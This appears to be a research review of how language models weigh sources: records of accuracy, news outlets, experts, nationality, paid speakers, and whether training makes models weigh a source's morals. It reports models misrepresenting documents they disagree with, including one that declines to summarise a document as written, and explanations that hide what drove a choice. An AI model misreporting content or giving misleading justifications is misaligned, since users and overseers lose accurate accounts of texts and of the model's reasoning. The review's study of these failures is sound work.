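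Other evidence suggests that agreeing with users and responding to credible sources depend on some of the same weights. Without using examples of other sources, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users in each of two smaller models. Setting those weights to zero also made the models less responsive to credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples.

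Both findings can be true. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were almost parallel, possibly because a large shared part encodes that someone has endorsed an answer and a smaller part encodes who did. This is their interpretation, since their experiments did not isolate the shared part.

### Recognising the better source without using it

A model can respond poorly to reliability because it fails to identify the better source, or because it identifies the better source but doesn't use that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) distinguished these possibilities with invented scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked a model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim had more support. They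 then swapped the records and asked again.

The two sources differed only in their records, so a listener forced to choose should always pick the claim from the source with the better record. Swapping the records should change every choice, a difference of 100 percentage points. The researchers also varied how many reports supported a claim and where they came from. A separate piece of evidence should make a claim more convincing, but a repeated report or a second messenger with the same evidence should not. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices.

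| Model | Identified the better record | Swapped records | Repeated report | Second messenger, same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

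All five models could identify the source with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol always used that information when choosing between claims. GPT-5.4 made almost no use of the records, yet it distinguished well between independent evidence and repetition. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly gave some weight to repetition. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite mistake and became less likely to choose a claim when the same report appeared twice. A model can therefore use source records correctly and still mishandle repetition.

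Irrelevant features sometimes affected choices more than the records did. In Qwen3.5, reversing the order of the two reports moved the choices by about 44 points, while swapping the records moved them by less than one point.

This model could use the records when the prompt made them prominent. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all scenarios. It reached 64.4 points when they also organised the facts by source and added a general principle for weighing evidence. The same treatment barely changed the records' influence in a smaller, nine-billion-parameter Qwen model.

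Because the models had to choose a side, these experiments show whether they favoured the better source, but not whether they believed it to the right degree. A model that gave the better source a 51% chance of being right would choose it as often as one that gave it a 90% chance.

### How the wording and the question change the result

Asking a model for a probability may not solve that problem, because the answer depends on how the researcher asks. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was before and after one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely.

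Jhang introduced the new information either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, information presented as learned moved the models' estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Attributing it to an unnamed speaker reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. Some reduction is sensible because the speaker might be wrong. Jhang does not say whether the reduction was the right size, because the materials specify only the direction in which each piece of information should move the estimate.

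Hearsay also made models more likely to move their estimates in the wrong direction. The share of such reversals rose from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo 2 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang concludes that hearsay does more than weaken the evidence. Noise is another possible explanation, at least for the small models. When asked the same question twice, OLMo 2 gave estimates that differed by 7.7 points on average. Random variation of that size will produce more reversals when the true movement is smaller.

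The form of the question sometimes had a much larger effect than the source. Jhang asked either for a single probability or for five possible probabilities with weights, and averaged the five. The averages were less often close to 0% or 100%, but in some models they also moved much less in response to new information. OLMo 2's average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's hardly changed, from 22.0 to 22.5. The two models therefore appear about equally responsive to new information when asked for one estimate, but Claude appears more than three times as responsive when they are asked for five.

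## How do assistants treat experts, news outlets, nationalities and interested parties?

Outside experiments, a prompt rarely states how accurate a source is. An assistant that reads a claim from a newspaper, a professor or a salesman has to estimate the source's reliability from its label and what the assistant learned in training. Models often misjudge the reliability of real news outlets and also make too little use of their own estimates.

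### News outlets

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a news outlet had given a certain figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They used 132 real outlets, including popular and obscure ones of both high and low reliability, as measured by a score that combines several established sets of ratings.

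An outlet's reliability had almost no relation to how much the model changed its answer, although a model that uses reliability should change its answer more for a reliable outlet. The rank correlation between the two was only about 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orders match exactly. When the researchers compared trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable outlet produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The correlation with an outlet's popularity was about twice as strong (0.07) but still tiny.

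To find out why, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability before revising their answers.

| What they compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Change in answer and actual reliability, with no rating | 0.03 |
| Change in answer and actual reliability, after rating the outlet | 0.089 |
| Model's rating and actual reliability | 0.41 |
| Change in answer and model's own rating | 0.46 |

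The models' ratings of outlets were somewhat accurate but often wrong, and the models only partly used them when revising their answers. They may have used them even less than the last figure suggests. They gave each rating in the same step as the revised answer, so a model could rate an outlet poorly because the outlet's figure looked wrong. If the ratings had depended only on the outlet, and reliability had affected the answers only through the ratings, the correlation between the answers and actual reliability should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but it was half that.

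How much a model changes its answer should depend on how sure it was and how far the new figure was from its own, as well as on the outlet's reliability, so a perfect correlation with reliability would not be ideal. The models kept their first answer in nearly half of the trials, often because it was correct. An outlet's record on news stories may also be a poor guide to whether it would misquote a survey from 1973. These points justify a modest correlation, but they don't explain why an outlet's popularity influenced the models more than its reliability did.

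Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at using the source's reliability. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 0.032. However, GPT-5 is more than a year old, and GPT-6 Sol made full use of sources' records in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Those records were in the prompt, whereas a model has to remember an outlet's reputation from training.

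Models can recall the reputations of famous outlets quite well. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave an image-reading model screenshots of the same articles with different newspaper names at the top, and asked whether each came from a credible news source. The log-odds of "yes" ranged from 6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the order correlated at 0.88 with ratings from the news-assessment website Media Bias/Fact Check, although with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. The model made some mistakes between nearby outlets in the ranking, such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

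The newspaper's name had about 1.8 times as much effect as whether the article cited proper evidence or contained warning signs. Liao and Cao see this as a failure because the name overrides the evidence. But they asked about the source, not about whether the article was true, so the name should count for more than one article's content. Their results are also compatible with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, because a model can rank famous newspapers correctly when asked, have much less information about obscure ones, and use little of this information when it revises an answer.

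### Institutions and repeated claims

Models also favour some kinds of source over others, even when the particular source is invented. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. It measured how much adding the source names changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts.

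We can't score these choices for accuracy because the sources and facts are made up, but the order is still a sensible default. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject, so a civil registry might supply a person's date of birth, and it is more likely to be right than an anonymous account. They caution that no order is right in every context, because interest groups can capture institutions and individuals sometimes know more than institutions do.

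Repetition could reverse the preference. The researchers compared a government agency with social media accounts in three ways:

- When two different accounts each presented the same table, the models' preference shifted by 34 percentage points on average toward the accounts.
- When one account presented its table twice, the shift was 30 points, even though the repeated table added no evidence.
- When both accounts appeared above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points.

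The models responded mainly to the number of copies. Most of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested reacted much less to a repeated report, so current assistants may not have this weakness.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's stated preferences between sources can differ from the choices it makes. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly to choose between news outlets, scientific journals or online shops. They then showed the models pairs of items with the same content but different source labels and asked, for example, which news story met higher journalistic standards. The two methods produced similar rankings for some models and quite different ones for others, and the direct questions usually produced stronger preferences. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour news accounts with fewer followers when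 asked directly, but tended to choose those with more when comparing labelled items.

*Whose Facts Win?* found the same problem. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the model clearly preferred one source when resolving a conflict but chose the other when asked directly.

A rating can also suggest a bias that doesn't affect decisions. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that models rated the same answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself instead of another model. But in a matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. The errors may have been so obvious that the label couldn't make a difference.

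Some of the preferences Khan and colleagues measured follow expertise. When models chose between otherwise equivalent papers, they picked the one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. But for papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist conference, perhaps because they had little information about the conference.

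A model must also recognise a source before it can use what it has learned about that source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave the service's name, but in only 53% when it gave the service's X account name. An impostor could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted outlet's.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, the models' choices changed, so the names had a large effect.

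Khan and colleagues reason that a model that judged only by content would treat identical stories equally. Under Bayes' rule, however, a reader who can't check a story's facts has good reason to prefer the version from the more accurate outlet. The study measured the models' preferences but didn't compare them with the outlets' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the models had a political bias or were responding sensibly to reliability.

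### Experts, friends and other models

Models give human experts much more weight than friends or other AI models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes/no questions and told them that a number of experts, friends or AI models (one, three, five or nine) had all given the same answer. The table shows how often the four models gave the wrong answer when nine sources supported it.

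| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Sources labelled as friends had about the same influence as those labelled as AI models. By design, every kind of source was right half the time, but the prompts didn't say so. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the label and doesn't test whether the models being studied could detect a useless source.

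Bajaj and Tiganj could measure log-odds for one model, Llama 3.3. On the reading questions, the log-odds of a wrong answer rose by 7.97 when nine experts supported it, by 3.70 when nine AI models did, and by 2.31 when nine friends did. If the nine answers were independent, these shifts would be correct for experts who are each right 71% of the time, AI models that are each right 60% of the time, and friends who are each right 56% of the time.

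The figure for AI models may be defensible, though it looks low given that the four tested models answered 88% to 90% of these questions correctly without help. Language models often make the same mistakes. If all nine always did, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one answer, and a single source that is 88% accurate justifies a shift of only 2.0. The shift for experts is harder to defend, because the models could check the answer against the passage in the prompt.

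When one human expert and one AI model disagreed, the tested models rarely changed their answers. When they did, they moved toward the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When a friend took the expert's place, they moved toward the AI model more often than toward the friend. This ranking seems sensible for factual questions, though it is less clear who counts as an expert on moral ones.

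A source can also gain influence by sounding like an expert. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a source that disagreed with three others had little effect on a model's estimate if it gave only a number. If it described a plausible method and reported statistics, the model's estimate moved much closer to the source's. Impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. For example, one source reported a margin of error 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be around 4 points. Across three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way to the dissenting source's estimate when the statistics were impossible and 68% when they were valid.

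When the researchers asked the models to review the claim by itself, all six identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting a subtler statistical error in a marketing example.

### Sources with something to gain

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models respond to a source's motive at all. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a counting game in which they saw either another player's advice or the answer that player had privately written down. Both models shifted their own answers further toward the private answer, which the other player had no reason to distort, than toward the advice. They also gave the other player more weight when cooperating than when competing.

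In the next experiment, people with different incentives and different relationships to the listener recommended financial products, property or medical treatments. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with a rational standard in which the speaker values a combination of two rewards:

*λ* × listener's reward + (1 − *λ*) × speaker's reward

Here *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener estimates how likely such a speaker is to recommend a good product versus a bad one, and adjusts its belief about the product accordingly.

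Wu and colleagues applied this standard using each model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives. For four large models that answer without extended reasoning, the models' judgments correlated with the standard at 0.79 to 0.91, and even more closely with human participants' judgments, at 0.92 to 0.94. The three reasoning models did worse (0.33 to 0.72). DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the speaker addressed it directly and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, which is the more usual role for an assistant.

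The models' judgments nearly stopped matching the rational standard when the advertising was real. Three models judged products from the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. With ordinary prompts, their correlations with the standard ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. They did somewhat better on short transcripts than on long ones, so other details may have reduced the weight they gave to the sponsor's payment.

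The gap between the two experiments probably overstates how much worse the models became. The written scenarios deliberately included very different incentives, whereas sponsors had paid almost all the YouTube speakers, and correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation. A transcript may also describe the product's features, which should affect a judgment of quality but which the rational standard leaves out.

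Neither experiment tested whether the products were good. A high correlation means that a model discounted the right speakers more than others, but not that the discounts were the right size. A model that consistently made half the necessary correction for bias could still have a correlation of 1.

### Nationality and expected opinions

Some labels change a model's judgment because the model associates the source with certain views. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on political, social and health topics. The models rated each statement once with no author and again with various invented authors, such as "a person from China", "a person from France" or another AI model.

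The models agreed less with statements when the author was Chinese. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2% overall and 24.4% on international politics. The drop on international politics was 14.2% in Grok 2 and 2.6% in OpenAI's o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5% could have been due to chance. However, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese.

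DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement favouring universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American, because the proposal did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale therefore think the models were judging how well a statement matched the author's supposed national viewpoint, rather than showing general hostility to Chinese people.

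If this is right, the models partly answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. We can't check most of the ratings for accuracy because they concern opinions, but nationality has almost no bearing on whether an argument the reader can see is good. An unexpected opinion, like a statement against interest, is if anything more likely to be sincere, yet the models lowered their agreement with these opinions.

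A model's explanation of its choice doesn't always reveal the effect of a label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) examined models that compared pairs of texts and justified their choices. Labels giving the author's age changed the choices, but the explanations almost never mentioned age. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their explanations, although ethnicity had almost no consistent effect on their choices. A developer who looked for bias only in the explanations would miss the effect of age and overestimate the effect of ethnicity.

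The same kind of author label can also raise one model's scores and lower another's. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which tested more recent models, found that Anthropic's model scored texts higher when their labels named a rival company's model, while Google's scored them lower.

### Does trust carry over from one subject to another?

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people forecast each week whether the river would rise or fall. The prompt listed the results of 20 forecasts by each person. One had been right 18 times and the other 10, no better than guessing. Six models then judged new claims, each endorsed by one forecaster or the other. Some claims gave natural causes for local events, such as goat pens causing a fever, and others blamed spirits for the same events.

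The table shows how many percentage points more probable the models considered a claim when the accurate forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
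| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Only the first column has an obvious standard for judging the models. A record of 18 out of 20 suggests an accuracy of about 86%, allowing for its short length. If a forecast has a 50% chance of being right before anyone endorses it, the difference between the two forecasters should be about 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen were close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record too little weight.

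The questions about natural causes have no correct answers, but a record of predicting river levels is surely weaker evidence about the cause of a fever than about the river. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the accurate forecaster as much extra credit on claims about natural causes as on claims about the river, which looks like too much. Llama gave the forecaster hardly any extra credit on the claims about natural causes.

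Almost none of the trust carried over to spiritual causes. This may be partly because the models rated spiritual claims very unlikely even without an endorsement, which left less room for a difference in percentage points. But this can't be the whole explanation for Sonnet, because it gave unendorsed spiritual claims a 4.9% chance on average, and full trust in an 86% accurate source would have raised that to about 25%.

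To test this further, Guan told the models that they lived in a village where people believe spirits exist. Spiritual claims now started between 26% and 63%. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the accurate forecaster's endorsement still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 for natural causes. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so its earlier result probably reflected the low starting point.

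All six models also trusted the accurate forecaster less on natural causes when the forecaster credited their record to a river spirit instead of a measuring post. Some reduction is reasonable, because such a belief suggests a poor understanding of how nature works. But GPT-5 reduced its trust too much, going from preferring the accurate forecaster by 11.5 points to preferring the one who was guessing by 4.7 points.

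Guan also found that most models reversed the preference for scientists that Hoogeveen and colleagues found in people. They rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader, but usually favoured the scientist when the same sentences used physics terms. The models' ratings seem to depend on whether the speaker suits the subject, which can indicate expertise but doesn't help when the statement is meaningless.

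### Where do these preferences come from?

Tests of released models can't show which part of training produced a preference. Germani and Spitale suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have rewarded models for appearing politically sensitive, but they did not test this. The pretraining text could have had the same effect, since it contains many statements about what the Chinese government expects its citizens to say.

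Guan describes a similar uncertainty. Religious writing often treats mystery as valuable, while scientific writing treats it as a problem to solve, so a model could learn to separate religion from science before any post-training. Developers may also train assistants to avoid judging matters of faith.

Khan and colleagues compared two models built from Llama 3.1, one that Meta trained to follow instructions and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and found markedly different source preferences. Since the two share a base model, later training must account for much of the difference. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, and it doesn't show which of the two models is closer to the base model.

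*Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that, in the pipelines it examined, post-training made models rely more on methodical-sounding text without teaching them to check the numbers. This is evidence about the appearance of expertise, but it doesn't show how training affects trust in a named newspaper, a paid adviser or a foreign author.

Researchers could investigate some of these questions with existing materials. *Whose Facts Win?* measured the probabilities of two answer letters, a method that also works on base models. Three of its 13 models belong to the OLMo 2 family, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Running the same conflicts through each checkpoint would show whether the preference for institutions and the tendency to favor repeated claims appeared before assistant training.

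## Do assistants give a source's morality more weight than its credibility?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this question. Such a test would vary the accuracy and moral character of sources independently, and measure how much each source changes a model's answers before and after preference training. Indirect evidence suggests that moral impressions affect some models' judgments of unrelated things, but it gives little reason to think that preference training makes models distrust accurate sources of bad character.

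### Grammar, prices and moral wrongs

Moral content can distort a model's judgment of things unrelated to morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. In a second set, they kept the acts and varied the price of an object in the background, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Models rated the acts' morality, the sentences' grammar and the objects' value from −10 to 10.

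People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but many models did not keep the two separate. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that had a small grammatical mistake but described paying for clean water in poor villages.

The table shows how closely five models' ratings followed the morality of the act and how closely they followed what the models were supposed to rate. Ideally, the morality columns would be near 0 and the others near 1.

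| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Value ratings and morality | Value ratings and real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

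The interference was mostly one-way, since grammar and price hardly affected the models' moral ratings. When the researchers reversed a "moral" direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its value ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer.

The models may have been reacting to unpleasant content rather than immorality. To check, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things, such as a hot bath or a dead rat. Pleasantness had about half as much influence on grammar ratings as morality did (0.18 against 0.37 on average). Pleasantness explained more of the effect on value ratings, at least in some models.

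Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the conflation from grammar ratings in all 11 models that had shown it, and from value ratings in 15 of 19. The large closed models didn't show it in their ratings.

Cho and colleagues also compared three base models with their chat versions. Base models are bad at using rating scales, so the researchers looked only at activations. They measured how strongly a sentence's position along the moral direction predicted its position along the directions for grammar and price. Both versions of all three models mixed these values up, so the conflation begins in pretraining. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the base and chat versions were statistically indistinguishable.

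In Mistral Small, the correlations in the two versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a difference above 1 means one version had a positive correlation and the other a negative one. Post-training clearly changed how this model relates moral value to other kinds of value, but a change of sign isn't simply an increase or decrease in conflation.

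In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of 14 base and chat models for directions that distinguish moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They too report that these distinctions emerge in pretraining, and they add that post-training selectively changes them. If morality affects a released assistant's other judgments, the same may well have been true of its base model.

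It is unclear how far this applies to belief in claims. The sentences are in the first person, so the wrongdoer is also the narrator, but the models never had to assess whether the narrator was right about anything.

### Kindness and competence

A moral impression could affect belief in a claim by making the source seem less competent or less honest. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied how models combine these qualities. They described people as high or low in competence, benevolence (wishing well to whoever relies on them) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Five models from OpenAI and Google, and a group of human participants, then made decisions about these people:

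- how highly to rate a manager
- how much to lend a business owner
- how much to give someone setting up a charity
- how many days to travel with a guide
- how many hours to leave children with a babysitter

People showed a stronger halo effect than the models did. If they saw someone as competent, they usually saw that person as kind and honest too, while the models kept the three judgments more separate. On this evidence, models are less likely than people to lower their estimate of someone's skill because of a bad act.

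Benevolence influenced the models' decisions more than people's. In most scenarios it increased the models' trust even after Lerman and Dover controlled for competence and integrity, the two qualities people mainly relied on. The models differed, and some treated benevolence as a drawback in decisions about loans and donations.

In the manager scenario, the models seem to have responded more strongly than people to all of the manager's traits, not to benevolence in particular. Describing the manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. For benevolence, the increases were 3.29 and 1.49. Integrity was the best predictor of trust in all five models.

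It is reasonable to weigh benevolence in these decisions, because a babysitter's kindness affects how she will treat the children. Her kindness has little to do with whether she is right about grapefruit, though. Lerman and Dover asked how far to rely on what someone will do, so their results don't show whether the models would also be more inclined to believe a kind person. They tested only finished models, so we can't tell whether training increased the weight they give to benevolence.

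The results of a much smaller study fit the moral hypothesis better. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five released models to rate a student's trustworthiness and moral character. The combined rating rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken the student's iPad, even though that is no sign that the student is trustworthy. People's ratings rose by 0.5 points.

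In another scenario, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. The witness's university changed a sentencing judgment by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale in the four models that answered, and by 1.5 points in people.

The models were therefore more affected by sympathy than people were, and less by credentials. But Liu ran each prompt only ten times per model and used a single scenario for each comparison. Both universities are also good, so giving little weight to the difference between them may be the better judgment.

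### Condemning someone for a correct answer

Models can also condemn a person for reasoning that the models themselves use. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that psychologists had already given to people. In the problem, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then revised their estimates after learning that the man or the woman had recently performed surgery.

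The models also estimated how many male or female doctors and nurses perform surgery, and Vitali and Banaji used each model's estimates to calculate the answer Bayes' rule required. Across 840 sessions, both models came close to that answer, as people had. The models gave more rigid estimates than people did, and almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery.

The models then evaluated a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way. In the original study, people had judged someone unintelligent and immoral for saying that a surgeon was more likely to be a man, and often called that person sexist. The models judged the person even more harshly than people had.

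Judging the person immoral may be defensible, if using even an accurate statistic can wrong an individual, but judging them incompetent is much harder to defend, since their reasoning was correct by the models' own estimates.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that moral disapproval lowers a model's opinion of someone's ability. But the same statement was evidence of both the person's morals and reasoning, so the models may have misjudged the reasoning. To separate the two, a study would need to show the person doing something objectionable and then reasoning correctly about an unrelated problem. It would also need to check whether the models then believed the person less, because a low rating doesn't always affect decisions.

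### When a model objects to the claim itself

The best evidence about training comes from Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, which found that models misreport documents they disagree with. The experiments used 940 pairs of documents, and the two documents in each pair differed only in their claim. The pairs covered safety topics (misinformation and prejudice), facts and mathematics, and subjective questions on which the models had no firm view.

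A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even with a separate disclaimer. The table shows how many percentage points each model's rate of faithful summaries fell when the model disagreed with the document.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training (DPO) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 (70B) | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
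| Olmo 3 (7B) | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training widened the gap in all four models, and the final reinforcement learning stage did little to reduce it. The gap grew on both kinds of topic with firm answers. In the smaller Tülu model, it rose from 10.8 to 52.4 points on safety topics and from 6.1 to 21.0 points on facts and mathematics. There was almost no gap on subjective questions before or after preference training.

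A likely reason for the increase on facts and mathematics is that post-training makes models much more confident in their own answers. Moral disapproval can't be the reason, because nobody considers an arithmetic error immoral. Greater confidence could also explain part of the increase on safety topics, where models are presumably just as confident that vaccines don't cause autism.

Preference training also seems to affect safety topics differently from other topics. To include the base model in the comparison, Zahraei and colleagues measured the probability each Olmo 3 7B checkpoint assigned to a fixed set of summaries. On average, every checkpoint assigned higher probability to faithful summaries than to unfaithful ones. On safety topics, this preference dropped sharply after DPO and ended up weaker than in the base model, whereas on other topics it ended up stronger.

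Safety data seem to explain only a small part of the effect. When the researchers left the safety examples out of post-training, the final gap on safety topics fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, a drop of less than a fifth. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

These figures don't support Zahraei and colleagues' claim that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. Examples the filter missed are unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because filtering cut the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. DPO also widened the overall gap by nearly as much without the safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1).

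Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain the preferences of Tülu 3's reward model either. In pairs of otherwise similar answers, it favoured the one faithful to the document 94% of the time when the document made a directly prejudiced claim, but only 50% of the time for health misinformation and 23% for simple factual errors. If the reward model mainly penalised repeating immoral claims, the figure for prejudiced claims should have been among the lowest.

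The researchers found this pattern using answers they built from templates. When they used model-written answers instead, the reward model tended to favour the unfaithful ones on safety topics. They suggest that these answers were fluent corrections and that the reward model favoured them for their quality.

Repeating the DPO stage with pairs that favoured faithful summaries halved the gap to 10.7 points, but the supervised checkpoint from which that stage started had a gap of only 6.3 points. Part of the improvement over ordinary DPO may be because the 1,119 new pairs changed the model less. The researchers didn't measure whether these pairs made the model less safe.

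Misreporting a claim is also different from disbelieving it. When a document claimed that same-sex parents harm their children psychologically, GPT-4o summarised it as finding "no evidence" of harm, but this doesn't show how much the document changed the probability GPT-4o would assign to the claim. A reader who is sure a claim is false should hardly change their mind after reading one study, but should still be able to say what the study concluded.

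The source always seemed respectable, so the models were reacting to what it claimed, not its character. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before summarising a document it disagreed with on a safety topic, it nearly always concluded that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. Its objection to the claim lowered its opinion of the source, whereas the moral hypothesis is that a low opinion of the source's morals lowers belief in the claim.

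### How strong is the case?

The most relevant evidence on bad intentions counts somewhat against the hypothesis. The malicious actor in the tests by Guo and colleagues was both immoral and dishonest, yet the models still moved slightly toward its answer. They discounted this source heavily, but its dishonesty alone justifies that, so the experiment can't show whether immorality added to the penalty.

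The other findings support only parts of the hypothesis. In some models, morality affects unrelated ratings, but the underlying conflation exists before post-training, and reasoning removes most of it. Preference training makes models misreport claims they object to, but most of that effect remains when safety data is left out of training, and some of it occurs in mathematics. Models give kindness more independent weight than people do when deciding whom to rely on, but kindness is often relevant to those decisions.

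The claim that preference training makes models give too much weight to a source's moral standing is therefore unproven. A narrower effect is still plausible. Safety data may make a model slightly less willing to accept a disreputable person's claim about a sensitive subject. There is no direct evidence that an assistant would discount a cruel pharmacologist's claim about grapefruit, or that its base model would discount it less.

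### An experiment that could settle the question

Guan's experiment gives two invented river forecasters known records of accuracy, which is half of the necessary design. A decisive experiment would also vary the forecasters' moral character and repeat the test at each training stage.

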